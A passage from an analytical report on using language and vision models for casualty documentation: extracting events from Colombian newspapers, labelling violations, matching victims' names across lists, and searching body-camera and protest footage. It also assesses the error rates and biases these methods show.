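*Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (Anderson, Benítez and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project that extracted whole events from about 235,000 scanned newspaper articles. The Colombian non-profit Cinep had collected the articles, which were in Spanish and dated from 1992 to 2022. Google's OCR program converted the scans to text, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then answered 32 questions about each article and summarized it.

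The team kept only articles about a specific violent event. It also dropped 59,380 that covered several events, because the model tended to mix up the victims and places of different attacks. People then checked 514 of the remaining articles, chosen at random.

| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| Location | 98.6% |
| Attacking group | 96.0% |
| Any violence | 90.2% |
| Number of victims | 89.7% |
| Type of violence | 86.6% |
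| Type of victim | 84.6% |

Anderson and colleagues call this comparable to human performance on scans that are often hard to read, which seems fair for location and attacker. But the team ran the check after removing the articles that confused the model most, so the results cover only the easier part of the archive. They also don't measure how many real events the filters removed.

Asking directly whether the FARC guerrillas took part worked better than asking who the attacker was. But this approach requires a list of possible perpetrators beforehand, and a small or new armed group might not be on it.

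Most of the wrong victim numbers came from articles that mentioned several sets of victims. In one, 14 people had died and 23 had been injured, and the model entered 14 victims, which is correct only as a count of deaths. The mistake was partly due to the question, which used "victims" for both the dead and the injured. Asking about each group separately might avoid it.

OCR left the text of four of the 514 articles unreadable, and the model answered the questions anyway. At that rate, 100,000 articles would yield nearly 800 invented sets of answers. The team then excluded every article with fewer than 500 characters of text, which catches scans that produced almost nothing but wouldn't catch a long page of garbled text.

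The extracted summaries can also add details missing from official records. The state's National Center for Historical Memory records a bombing by the air force in San Pablo in June 2011 with one victim, whom its public data don't name. The summary of a matching article gives the victim's name, Adinson de Jesús Baquero Valencia, and his age, 17. It also includes preliminary forensic findings of four gunshot wounds, which fit badly with a bombing and don't appear in the official entry.

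Still, the result is a table of events dated only to the month. To compare it with a casualty list, someone would have to go back to the articles for each victim's name and date of death.

### Labelling the violence

Deciding whether a text describes a killing, a threat or a lawful arrest takes judgement, and people disagree about it too. *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* (Nemkova, Ubani and Albert, 2025) used 1,000 posts from Telegram news channels, mostly about the war in Ukraine and nearly all in Russian. Two native speakers marked whether each post referred to a human rights violation. They disagreed on 184 posts, which a third person with expertise in the field then decided. In the final labels, 517 posts referred to a violation.

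GPT-4, the best of the five models, found 92% of those posts, and 78% of the posts it flagged were correct. It flagged about 610 posts, 18% too many, even though it labelled 82% of all the posts correctly. In one setting, a small Llama model flagged about 980 posts, nearly all of them, and in another, Claude 2 flagged only about 290. Much better models have since replaced all three, so these error rates are out of date. The experiment still shows that a chart of "violations per month" can depend heavily on which model labelled the posts, and that switching models halfway through a war could create a false trend.

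A post that mentions a violation is also not evidence of a separate violation. Many posts may refer to the same one.

### Errors that lean one way

A model that gets 90% of its records right can still produce a badly wrong total if its errors are mostly too high or mostly too low. These errors add up, and processing more documents doesn't help. Errors that are too high about as often as too low largely cancel out over thousands of records.

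Suppose 90 articles each report one death and ten articles each report 20, for a total of 290 deaths. The model records the single deaths correctly. Each of the other ten articles lists the dead in two groups, and the model records only the first, entering 12 deaths instead of 20. It has processed 90% of the articles correctly, but its total of 210 deaths is 28% too low.

The Colombian errors could have had this effect, since they were concentrated in articles with several sets of victims. Anderson and colleagues report how many numbers were wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, so readers can't work out from the 89.7% figure how far off a total would be.

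HRDAG has found a one-sided error in a 2026 model. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a search through about 2.8 million pages of California police records for letters telling officers that they were under investigation. GPT-4o mini first labeled a sample, and people who checked some of its labels found 88% correct, 7% wrong and 5% unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the labels and agreed with human judgments on 91.5% of the roughly 460 pages that people had also judged.

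On borderline pages, however, Claude wrongly included a page about three times as often as it wrongly excluded one. If that ratio holds for all 39 or so disagreements, Claude wrongly included about 29 pages and missed about 10 letters. Andrews's published scores imply that roughly 109 of the pages were such letters, so Claude would have counted about 128, or nearly 18% too many.

Andrews acknowledged this bias but did not correct it. That is reasonable because the labels served to train a small program that picks out pages for people or larger models to read, and a reader can discard a wrong page in seconds. The labels would be a poor basis for reporting how many officers were under investigation unless someone first measured the errors and corrected the total.

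### One event in many articles

Ten newspapers may report the same massacre over several days, and extracting records from them produces one row per article. In a sample of 2,245 Colombian articles that Anderson and colleagues labelled by hand, 734 described just 189 events. Counting each row as an event would have overstated the total by 545. The duplicates would particularly inflate the count of large, well-publicised attacks.

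The team trained a program to recognise pairs of articles about the same event by comparing their wording, places and dates. On a test with equal numbers of duplicate and non-duplicate pairs, it found 95% of the duplicates but wrongly joined 28% of the other pairs. The team therefore set a much stricter cut-off, at which the share of duplicates came close to the share in the hand-labelled sample. The team also required every article in a group to match every other, which prevents long chains of doubtful links. Deduplication removed 27% of the articles and left 78,685 events.

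Choosing the cut-off this way should make the total roughly right, but the program may still have joined the wrong articles, because two killings by the same group in the same town in the same month can look very alike. For each event, the team also kept the article that filled in the most fields, which may not be the one with the final death toll.

Police files can also spread one incident across several documents, as when a death in custody generates a police report, an internal investigation and a coroner's report. HRDAG's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025) explains how language models sorted more than a million pages of California records into over 15,000 incidents. People annotated a sample of the original documents, and HRDAG adjusted the models until they met its standard. HRDAG put precision ahead of recall because it considered wrong entries especially harmful.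 That is a sensible priority for a public database, but the article gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much the models missed.

Round-up articles, such as a report on a month of fighting, overlap with reports of single attacks, so using both can count the same deaths twice. Anderson and colleagues dropped round-ups on the assumption that the newspapers had also covered each event separately. Separate coverage seems least likely for small killings in remote areas, which may get only a line in a round-up. The UCDP keeps summary reports and subtracts the deaths it has already recorded, as *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) explains. If a report gives 100 deaths in a province and the dataset already has 70 of them as single events, the UCDP adds 30. This method loses fewer deaths, but it double-counts if the recorder doesn't notice that an event already in the dataset is part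 of the summary.

### Lists that come from the same sources

Extraction also makes it easy to produce new casualty lists, but lists that come from the same documents are not independent, so they are not ideal for capture-recapture.

Suppose 1,000 people have died and the newspapers have reported 400 of the deaths. Two organisations run different models over the same newspapers, and each model finds 360 of the 400, with 324 on both lists. The two-list formula gives 360 × 360 / 324 = 400. This estimates the number of deaths the newspapers reported, not the total, because the other 600 people could not appear on either list.

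In real cases, a shared source is harder to spot because it may be partly hidden. For example, one group reads newspapers, another collects social media posts that link to those newspapers, and a third combines everything it can find. As with copied records, analysts can deal with this only if each record keeps a reference to its original source. They can then treat everything from one source as a single list, however many organisations processed it.

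Using the same model on separate sources can also make the resulting lists dependent. If a model tends to miss people with single-word names, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in New Orleans, it will miss them in both a hospital register and witness statements, which makes the estimate too low. Checking which kinds of names are missing from each list would reveal this, but an overall accuracy score would not.

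Extracted lists can also overlap too little with other lists to give a reliable estimate of the total. Between 5.9% and 10.2% of the events from the Colombian newspapers matched an event in the National Center for Historical Memory's data, and the matches made up 11.5% to 19.8% of the centre's events. With these shares, the two-list formula would give a meaningless range of about 400,000 to 680,000 violent events. The centre's data run from 1970 to 2012 and the articles from 1992 to 2022, and events could be matched only by month, rough location, groups involved and type of violence.

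## Language models that match names across lists

After documents are turned into records, the records that describe the same person must be matched. The program that did this for the Syrian lists learned from more than half a million pairs of records that reviewers had labelled by hand. Language models have been trained on so many names in so many spellings that they can compare records with few or no labels, which suits groups that can't pay for that much reviewing. In published tests they match voters, companies and sanctioned people very well. Lists of war dead are harder to match because many people are on only one list and many of the dead are related to one another.

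### Three records, two brothers

Suppose a hospital lists Husayn Abd al-Rahman Qasim, aged 19, killed in Homs on 12 February 2012. A rights group that publishes in English lists Hussein Abdulrahman Kassem, aged 20, killed in Homs on 13 February. The two names are transliterations (spellings in Latin letters) of one Arabic name, حسين عبد الرحمن قاسم. Spellings vary because Arabic writing usually leaves out short vowels and people follow different conventions for the consonants. The surname, for example, can begin with a Q, a K or a G. The rights group also lists Hussein's brother, Hassan Abdulrahman Kassem, aged 17, killed in Homs on 13 February.

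Counting letter changes doesn't distinguish a variant spelling from a different name. It takes three single-letter changes to turn "Husayn" into "Hussein", which is the same name, and three to turn "Hassan" into "Hussein", which are different names that parents often give to brothers. Comparing the original Arabic removes the spelling problem, but the brothers' names, حسن and حسين, still differ by only one letter.

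In 2025 Khairova and Mozghova grouped the names of people in news coverage of the war in Ukraine by counting the letter changes between them. They treated two-word names as possible variants if they were up to three changes apart, because a stricter rule missed too many variants and a looser one grouped different people, such as John Bird and John Tory. Their rule would also group Hassan Kassem with Hussein Kassem.

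### Similar names as nearby numbers

The method that needs the least computing uses a language model to convert each record into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Training tends to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers. Because the training texts mention the same people and places under several spellings, "Husayn" and "Hussein" should end up close together. A program calculates each record's numbers once, then looks up the nearest records on the other list.

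*EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike 2026) describes a matching program that first collects candidates for each record: the 30 nearest records by embedding and the 30 that share the most letter fragments. A second model then reads the record together with each candidate and scores the pair, and the program picks the candidate with the highest score. The program needs no labelled examples and runs on the researcher's own computer, so the names aren't sent to an outside service.

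The first version, from January 2026, found the right record for 99% of Californian political candidates in a voter file and 90% of misspelt American city names. It also matched 84% of political parties' names in their own languages to the English versions, or 93% when it first narrowed the search by country. Two existing programs did worse on all three tasks. fastLink, which applies the Fellegi-Sunter rule, matched 23% of the candidates, 71% of the cities and 10% of the parties. fuzzylink, which trains a small statistical model on labels from a large language model, matched 97%, 72% and 39%.

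These results slightly overstate EnsembleLink's advantage. fastLink is designed to combine several fields, but in the candidate test it had only a name. Dasanaike also rebuilt fuzzylink with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of running the original. More importantly for casualty lists, every record in the tests had a true match, and the programs had to choose a match for each one. A program that always chooses a match would wrongly match every victim who appears on only one list.

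### Asking whether two records match

A language model can also read two records and judge whether they describe the same person or company. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenSanctions Pairs* on 755,540 pairs of records from lists of sanctioned people, companies and politicians. Analysts had judged most of the pairs. The main measure was F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. GPT-4o scored 99.0, and a smaller model that can run locally scored 98.2. The matching program that OpenSanctions had been using scored 91.3.

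The pairs include two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who are both named Khalid Mehmood. The older program gave them a score of 0.98 out of 1, and only their identity numbers, home districts and fathers' names show that they are different people. A model that considers every field can tell such people apart if the records include those details.

But 77% of the pairs in this test were true matches, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 87. In casualty lists, most pairs are not matches. The published error rates imply that GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 4% of the non-matching pairs. Suppose two casualty lists yield 1,000 true matches and 10,000 pairs of similar records that belong to different people. At the same rates, the model would find about 990 of the true matches but also accept about 400 false ones, and its precision would fall from 99% to 71%.

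The models made two main errors, and both could easily occur in the Homs example. They missed matches between names in different scripts, and they rejected true matches over trivial differences, such as dates one day apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a precision of 99% but missed 8% of the matches. Arabic script made up only 0.1% of the entries, so the test gives little idea of how the models would handle Arabic lists. In a separate test, *Proper Noun Diacritization for Arabic Wikipedia* (2025) asked GPT-4o to supply the missing vowels in 3,362 names. The model did reasonably well on common names and worse on rare ones and on names with several accepted spellings.

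Training a model on local names can make it much better at matching them. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to match Indian names at Dream11, a fantasy sports company that checks its users' identities. They first taught it to split about 10,000 names into first, middle and last parts, and then trained it on pairs of names. It had to learn that "SinghKirtan" can be Kirtan Singh, that "Rameshbhai" is Ramesh with a polite ending, and that "Vipin" and "Bipin" are different names. On 50,000 new pairs it scored 99.4, compared with 91.1 for GPT-4o with a few examples and 72.6 for a rule that counts letter changes.

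The data belong to the company, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The published scores imply that about four fifths of the pairs were matches and that GPT-4o wrongly accepted roughly four in ten of the rest. The task was also easier than matching casualties. The model saw only names, and when a user submits two documents, similar names are good evidence that both are theirs, whereas two victims called Ramesh Patel may be different people.

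### The October 2026 comparison

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) compares a newer version of EnsembleLink with fuzzylink, fastLink and Splink, another program based on the Fellegi-Sunter rule. This time the programs could decline to link a record. fuzzylink appears twice because its language model (GPT-5.2) normally labels some of the pairs being tested, which helps it. The fairer column shows fuzzylink trained on separate data, just as its competitors were tuned on separate data. The figures are F1 scores.

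| Test | EnsembleLink | fuzzylink, separate data | fuzzylink, test data | fastLink | Splink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina voters who had moved | 97.5 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| The same, with a fifth of voters missing from the second list | 96.1 | 94.3 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Companies, games, music, papers and products, with added noise | 83.2 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| Names of people, organisations and places in six languages, matched to English | 75.9 | 49.3 | 66.6 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
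| Place names in six languages | 70.1 | 28.8 | 50.7 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| The same, with country and region | 95.1 | 83.7 | 93.1 | 32.3 | 31.8 |

The methods perform almost equally on voters with a full name and a birth year, so a language model adds almost nothing when a list has clean fields in one alphabet. The large gap of 83.2 against 64.8 and 66.3 comes from records of companies and products, so it is weak evidence of how well the methods match victims' names.

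In a separate experiment, Dasanaike changed one thing at a time in voter records. The older programs did about as well as the language models when he added light spelling errors, dropped middle names or deleted values, and they led by four to six points on nicknames. They failed when first and last names were swapped or when names were in Cyrillic. When fields such as city and street were added, all the methods again had similar scores.

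The strongest case for language models in casualty work is therefore linking lists in different scripts. Embeddings alone ranked the right English name first for 67% of the names in six languages, compared with 29% for matching by letter fragments. Transliterating the names into Latin letters before comparing them is a poor substitute, with an F1 of 35. EnsembleLink also uses transliteration in some of its steps, but leaving it out lowered the score by only 0.7 points on the names in the fourth row and 2.8 on place names alone.

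The six languages include Arabic, but the published averages don't give a separate result for it. The names come from Wikidata, a database of people, places and organisations that are mostly well enough known for a model to have read about them. Most victims of war aren't, so 75.9 is probably too high for them. Adding a country and region to place names raised the score from 70.1 to 95.1, which suggests that a reliable date or district would help more than a better model.

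### People who are on only one list

When Dasanaike removed the true matches of a fifth of the voters, EnsembleLink wrongly linked 6.5% of those voters. Splink did so for 8.8%, fastLink for 1.8%, and fuzzylink, which labelled the test pairs, for 1.0%. With names in six languages, EnsembleLink wrongly linked 33.6% of the names that had no match, fuzzylink 28.9% and fastLink 88.4%.

These rates matter more for casualty lists, where far more than a fifth of the people may lack a match. In Gaza, 1,469 of the 3,190 people with obituaries were on neither of the other lists. If a program wrongly linked 6.5% of them, it would add about 95 false matches to the 1,721 real ones, and at 33.6% it would add about 490. Nobody has measured either rate on the Gaza data, but false matches on this scale would distort the estimate of unrecorded deaths.

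Much of this depends on the cutoff, the score a pair needs before the program links it. Dasanaike used labelled examples to set the cutoffs in the main comparison. With a standard cutoff that needs no labels, EnsembleLink's score fell by only 1.5 points on average, but on the voters with missing matches it fell from 96.1 to 89.2, below both fastLink and Splink. The program works without training labels, but a casualty recorder would still need some labels to use it safely.

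Analysts who want an estimate to reflect uncertainty about the matches need accurate probabilities. If a program gives each of 100 pairs a 70% chance of being a match, about 70 should be matches. On the voter data, the probabilities from fastLink and Splink were off by one or two percentage points on average. Those from fuzzylink were off by 7 points on the voter data and by 25 on names in six languages, where they were too low. EnsembleLink gives a ranking instead of a probability. After adjustment on a small labelled sample, all of the programs were off by about a point or less, which is another reason to label some pairs by hand.

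Checking the matches with a second AI system is less useful for obscure people. Dasanaike gave an AI agent with web search 100 of EnsembleLink's matches between names in different scripts. It reached no judgement on about a third, mostly little-known subjects or names shared by several people or places. It was right on more than nine in ten of the rest.

### Adding records to a group

Some victims have many records. The Sri Lankan database draws on more than 65 sources, so a matching program may need to decide whether a new record belongs with five or ten it has already linked. The natural approach is to show the language model the whole group and ask whether the new record belongs in it.

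Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, found that models more readily accept a new record as part of a group as the group gets larger. They used French records of companies that had won public contracts, where an official number, hidden from the models, shows which records belong together. For each of 266 companies, they showed a model one, two, four, eight or sixteen correct records, then asked whether a new record belonged with them. The new record came from either the same company or one with a similar name, and it stayed the same across group sizes.

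Going from one record to sixteen raised the rate of false matches in all six open-weight models, by between 13.5 and 32.3 percentage points. The largest increase was in Qwen2.5-32B, from 4.5% to 36.8%. The rate also rose in two closed models, from 0.5% to 24.5% in Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to 22% in Claude Haiku 5.5.

The models also found more of the true matches, with Qwen2.5-32B's share rising from 18% to 88%. Most of that gain came from labeling more pairs as matches. The chance that this model scored a true match above a false one rose only from 72% to 80%. When Han and colleagues made the cutoff strict enough to bring false matches back to their one-record level, only one of the six models still found clearly more true matches than it had with a single record, and three found fewer.

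This probably happens because each extra record adds something the new record might share, such as a town or a word in the name, while the new record's differences stay the same. Showing one record sixteen times didn't produce the effect, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain it. Three of the models even accepted records that they had rejected when comparing them with each member of the group separately.

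One wrong merge also made others more likely. Han and colleagues took a group of four correct records, replaced one with a record from a different company, and asked models whether a second record from that company belonged in the group. Qwen2.5-32B accepted it 55% of the time, up from 31% when all four records were correct. The acceptance rate rose in all six open models.

Telling the model to be sceptical didn't remove the problem, and neither did showing it only the last four records. Rechecking a group's members afterwards didn't improve the results. Han and colleagues recommend applying a single stricter cutoff before a record joins a group, and using labelled examples to set the cutoff to reach the precision the user needs. They tested this on 2,572 records chosen to be easy to confuse. With the cutoff, five of the six models found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as they did when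 shown only the first record in each group, with no detectable loss of precision.

The remedy keeps precision from falling as groups grow, but it held precision at only about 70% to 90%. It also requires a score to apply the cutoff to, and the Claude models gave only answers. Qwen2.5-32B gave scores, but in groups of eight or more records it assigned over 99.99% probability to most of its wrong answers, so a cutoff on the ordinary probability scale couldn't filter them out.

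Larger groups did not produce more false matches on Czech and Bulgarian contract records, which included a full street address. A single record was enough to find 77% to 99% of the true matches there, and further records added little. Adding a street address to the French records didn't help, so the address alone doesn't explain the difference. In the Czech and Bulgarian data, a wrong merge still made further wrong merges more likely, raising the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B accepted the other company's records from 2.4% to 67.5%.

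The effect also disappeared when a model sorted a set of records into groups at once. Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025) proposed this method in *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* to save money, since one request can replace many comparisons. It worked best with about nine records of four different people or things at a time. But when Han and colleagues tried a similar format with larger sets, the models tended to leave true members out of groups, which for casualty lists would mean missed matches instead of false ones.

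### Families killed together

There is no known published test of a language model on a real casualty list, though someone may have run one. HRDAG describes the matching for Sri Lanka as largely manual and mentions no language model. *Entity Resolution with an Application to the El Salvadoran Conflict* (2019) uses real records of killings, but it predates these methods. The closest work, on names in news about Ukraine, covers anyone the articles mentioned, not a list of victims. The rest of this section is therefore inference from tests on companies, voters and sanctioned people.

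Siblings killed together can share a surname, a place and a date of death. If their Arabic names also give the father's and grandfather's names, three of the four parts are the same, and only the given name, age and sex can tell them apart. This is closer to the case of the French companies, where one record was weak evidence of identity, than to that of the Czech and Bulgarian companies.

Each way of using a language model could fail here. An embedding of the whole record would place a record for Hassan close to one for Hussein because most of the text is identical. That works for finding candidate matches but not for choosing between them.

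A model's answer to a yes-or-no question depends on its instructions. Smith and colleagues told the models that name variations are common and missing fields are normal, and that they should answer yes unless they found an explicit conflict. This makes sense for sanctions, where missing a match is dangerous. To match Husayn with Hussein in the Homs example, a model has to overlook differences of a year in age, a day in date and several letters in spelling, which leaves it less reason to keep Hassan separate. If the hospital had written only "son of Abd al-Rahman Qasim", the record would not conflict with either brother. The father's name, which helped to separate the two Khalid Mehmoods, counts here as evidence that the brothers are one person.

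Grouping records could make this worse. Once Hassan's record is grouped with Hussein's, the group contains two given names and ages from 17 to 20. A third brother aged 18 then looks less out of place than beside either record alone. Few victims have sixteen records, but in the French data four were enough to produce most of the rise in false matches. If a family of six were merged into two people, the documented count would lose four deaths from a single strike. Young children recorded without names would be the easiest to lose.

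This may not happen when the records are good. A full given name and an exact age might identify a sibling as well as an address identifies a Czech company. Most of the Gaza records also have identity numbers, which are enough to tell siblings apart. The risk is greatest for obituaries, nicknames and second-hand reports.

A simple rule prevents some of these errors. If neither list has duplicates, one person on the first list can match at most one person on the second, so the hospital's Husayn can't be both Hussein and Hassan. Dasanaike tried this rule on the voters, and it left accuracy almost unchanged, at 98.0%. The rule doesn't help if the hospital recorded only Husayn and the rights group only Hassan. In that case the program has to compare the given names separately, preferably in Arabic, and treat the shared surname, place and date as weak evidence.

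HRDAG already has much of what is needed to test whether language models wrongly merge the records of relatives who died together. Some of the pairs of Syrian records that its reviewers marked as non-matches probably belong to such relatives, and a test could measure how often a model matches them.

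## Vision models that search and check photographs and video

Investigators first learn of many killings from a photograph or clip with no name attached. Vision models can help them find the relevant moments in a mass of footage, recognise objects such as munitions, work out where and when the material was recorded, and judge whether it is genuine. The models are most useful for searching. They can guess locations well, but they make some errors that only a local person would notice, and even the best detectors of AI-made images miss a large share of the fakes that circulate online.

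### Searching an archive

The Bangladesh Protest Archive holds more than 10,000 images and videos of the 2024 uprising against Sheikh Hasina's government. *Using LLMs for Large-scale Video Analysis* (Eron, Edwards and Issacharoff, 2026) describes how researchers searched it with VSIN, a platform Issacharoff created. VSIN groups copies of the same video, including clipped and degraded ones, and uses length and quality to suggest which is the original. A general model such as Gemini then describes each 30-second segment. A researcher who types "pink shirt" gets the timestamps of the best matches, and another model draws a box around anything it classifies as a weapon.

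Researchers must confirm the groupings themselves, because the longest and sharpest copy isn't always the earliest. Someone may have run a blurry frame through an AI program that sharpens it by making up detail.

The descriptions also depend on the instructions. Eron and colleagues warn that a model told to document a student uprising may write "protester" where one told to look for threats to public order writes "rioter". The team therefore asked about things anyone could see or hear, such as police, smoke and gunshots, and left legal judgements to people. The article's examples are evidence that the search helped one team, but without error rates they don't show how much it missed.

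### The Rio de Janeiro raid

Human Rights Watch has given an unusually detailed account of a larger search. The search concerned a police raid, not a war, but war investigators also have to find the few minutes that matter in thousands of hours of footage.

On 28 October 2025 about 2,500 officers entered two low-income areas of Rio to arrest suspected members of Comando Vermelho, a drug-trafficking group. The operation left 122 people dead, five of them police officers. Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) reports that officials later handed over 8,800 pages of investigative records, the 122 autopsies and 4,400 hours of body-camera footage (nearly 4,000 according to the accompanying video) from nearly 500 officers. One person watching eight hours a day, five days a week, would need more than two years to watch all the footage.

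The organisation's software and models synchronised the recordings, mapped where each officer was, and scanned for gunshots and signs of tampering. Investigators could then follow the raid as one event instead of going through thousands of separate files.

To find tampering, the team trained a model to detect when something covered the lens of a camera that was still recording. In one clip, a large group of officers passes through an alley and the man wearing the camera quickly covers it. A voice warns that the team has a camera. Prosecutors later charged the officer with tampering.

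The model missed a case in which an officer struggled to pick the lock of someone's home, got the door open, then took off the camera and left it unattended for over an hour, presumably while inside. The lens was clear and the picture looked normal. Human Rights Watch then trained a second model to find "stale scenes", in which the picture stays the same for a long time. The organization eventually documented more than 250 obstructions, many of them during arrests, shootouts or entries into homes.

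People reviewed what the software produced. Human Rights Watch's *A Strategy of Death* (2026) describes "expert review" of both the footage and the autopsy files, which language models had also processed. Researchers interviewed 41 witnesses, relatives and officials, and analysed nearly 600 other videos and photographs.

A person can easily confirm an obstruction by watching the lens go dark in the clip, but the reason for it is harder to establish. Many officers set out with low batteries, so some gaps in the recordings may be innocent, and finding that a camera was left on a table doesn't show why it was left there. A pattern of obstructions at the moments of greatest interest is much stronger evidence than any single obstruction.

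The investigation's most striking finding is that no killing appears in the footage. This is plausible, because only 23% of the officers wore cameras and many of those cameras were covered or set aside. But nobody can confirm the finding by watching a clip, because it depends on the search having missed nothing. The unattended camera shows that a model finds only the kinds of events it was trained to find.

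Checking for missed events takes a lot of viewing. The footage contains about 26,400 ten-minute stretches. If reviewers spent 50 hours watching 300 of the unflagged ones, chosen at random, and found no obstruction, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the stretches contain one. As many as 260 stretches could still contain one, which is about the number of obstructions the whole investigation documented.

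### Recognising munitions

A model learns to recognise an object from many labelled pictures, and there are often too few of any one weapon. *Objects of violence* (2020) describes how a team made its own by rendering images of the Triple-Chaser, a tear-gas grenade, in the video game engines Unity and Unreal Engine. Some images were plainly artificial, while others recreated the settings in which people had photographed the real grenade. Because the software places the grenade in the scene, it can record the exact position, which saves labelling by hand. The team then ran its classifiers on frames from YouTube videos and built a web interface where researchers could look through the results.

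The VFRAME project built a detector for the BLU-63, a small bomb scattered by cluster munitions. Genetic Literacy Project's *How can we better expose 'silent' war crimes?* summarises a report on testing such a tool on footage of the war in Yemen to prepare for a legal challenge in Britain. The hope was to show patterns of attacks as well as single strikes. The researcher Jeff Deutch argued that hundreds of videos of attacks on hospitals could help show that the attacks were deliberate.

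It is unclear how much investigators still use these early detectors. Object detection is now an ordinary feature of platforms such as VSIN, where Eron and colleagues found it particularly useful for locating weapons. But a general weapon detector doesn't do the same job as one that distinguishes a BLU-63 from a harmless piece of metal.

False alarms do little harm when a person checks each result. An archive of 1,000 hours, sampled once a second, has 3.6 million frames. A detector that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 would produce 3,600 false alarms, which a reviewer who spends three seconds on each could clear in three hours. But if someone publishes the raw number of detections as the number of sightings, false alarms will inflate it. Copies of the same video would inflate it too, so the archive needs deduplication first.

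### Working out place and time

Investigators locate a video by matching what it shows to maps, satellite images and other footage. After the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, Human Rights Watch's eight-person digital team spent a week on this work, according to The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026). The team checked scores of photographs and videos, and compared satellite images from the previous 25 years with those taken after the attack.

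VSIN speeds up the first guess at where an image was taken. It uses Gemini, connected to Google's location services, to suggest coordinates and an address from signs, shopfronts and landmarks. In one image it identified a petrol station at the Barishal bus stand even though the word "Barishal" was only partly legible.

In two of its errors in Dhaka, the model read a sign correctly but misunderstood what it referred to. It placed one video at Sheikh Borhanuddin College because of a sign that marks the start of the road to the college. It placed an image in Fulbaria, rather than Chankharpul, because a police box belonged to the Fulbaria Traffic Zone, which includes Chankharpul. Errors this small would rarely matter in a casualty record that gives only the city or district, but they could matter a great deal to an investigator trying to work out which police unit was on the street.

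A researcher can check a suggested location against a map, but people who ask a chatbot about a photograph often get only a confident answer. In August 2025, Grok, the assistant built into X, and Mistral's Le Chat both wrongly said that a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a girl in Gaza, came from Yemen (AFP, 2025). AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* describes a similar error, in which a search for a match led to Reuters pictures of Yazidi refugees from 2014, none of which was the same image. During the war between Israel and Iran that June, NPR (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini a picture that both correctly said wasn't from that war but wrongly attributed to other military operations.

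Other reviews have found similar errors. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten images by photojournalists, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that the chatbots often got them wrong. ASL19 (2026), a group that counters misinformation about Iran, reviewed Grok's answers during the war that began in February 2026, including answers about the Minab strike. Grok gave wrong times and places for footage and confused real material with AI-made images. Its answers also changed with the language of the question, as ChatGPT's death tolls for airstrikes did.

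Chatbots have improved on some related tasks. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, and the chatbots did surprisingly well. But the questions were text-only, and journalists had already debunked some of the claims. In the same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked about fake images as well as false claims, and several models gave misinformation even after the charity had published corrections. A chatbot's answer about a war photograph is at best a lead, and a recorder who enters it as the place of death could attribute the death to the wrong war.

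### Counting bodies

To count the dead in a video, a program has to find the bodies in each frame and track each one across frames so that it is counted only once. It also has to recognise a body again when the camera pans away and back, or when somebody else films the same scene. This is record linkage using images instead of names, and the program can easily match the wrong bodies when they are in identical bags.

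Suppose one clip shows 25 bodies and another shows 30, and 15 of them are in both. Adding the counts gives 55, but there are 40 bodies. If nobody can tell which bodies appear twice, the safe minimum is 30, the number in the clip that shows more.

In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed large numbers of protesters, and videos of the bodies spread online despite an internet blackout. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Verified footage shows graphic scenes as bodies processed in Tehran morgue* (2026) explains how journalists checked three new clips from the Kahrizak morgue in Tehran against earlier ones. The brickwork and a blue sheet under one row of bodies matched a daytime video. A truck holding bodies stood in the same position relative to a bare tree, and the same man, in grey trousers and a dark jacket with lighter lapels, was working at its doors. The team concluded that both scenes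 at the truck were from the same day, 10 January.

At least 40 dead people are visible in the three clips. The clips are credible because they match the earlier footage, but adding the 40 to a count from that footage would probably count some people twice. Videos that show the same wall and the same truck on the same day probably show some of the same bodies.

Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking project, read the serial numbers on the body bags so that it would count each body only once, however many times it was filmed. A state television report meant to rebut claims about the death toll confirmed that the morgue numbers bodies in order and starts again from one every year. The report showed number 11,607 for a routine death on 7 January, just before the crackdown. The highest number visible in a social media video from 9 January was 12,554, so the morgue registered at least 947 bodies in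 between.

The starting number, 11,607 bodies by 7 January, fits the morgue's normal workload. The Iranian year begins in March, so that is about 40 bodies a day, and the previous year's average was 38. Not all 947 were victims of the crackdown, because 76 to 100 bodies would have arrived over two days anyway, at 38 to 50 ordinary deaths a day. That leaves about 850 to 870 more than usual.

The method depends heavily on a few digits. Factnameh took the highest number from one second of a 26-second clip, though it notes that other videos from that day show similarly high ones. Reading 12,554 as 12,854 would have added 300 dead. The numbers in the state broadcaster's own report reach only 12,166, which gives a lower figure of 559 bodies, but the government can hardly call that report a forgery. Neither figure covers people who died elsewhere or whose bodies never reached the morgue.

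### Telling real images from AI-made ones

Some detectors look for the traces that image generators leave in the pixels. General-purpose models can also check whether the scene makes sense. Both have trouble with the material investigators receive, which has often been compressed, cropped and forwarded many times.

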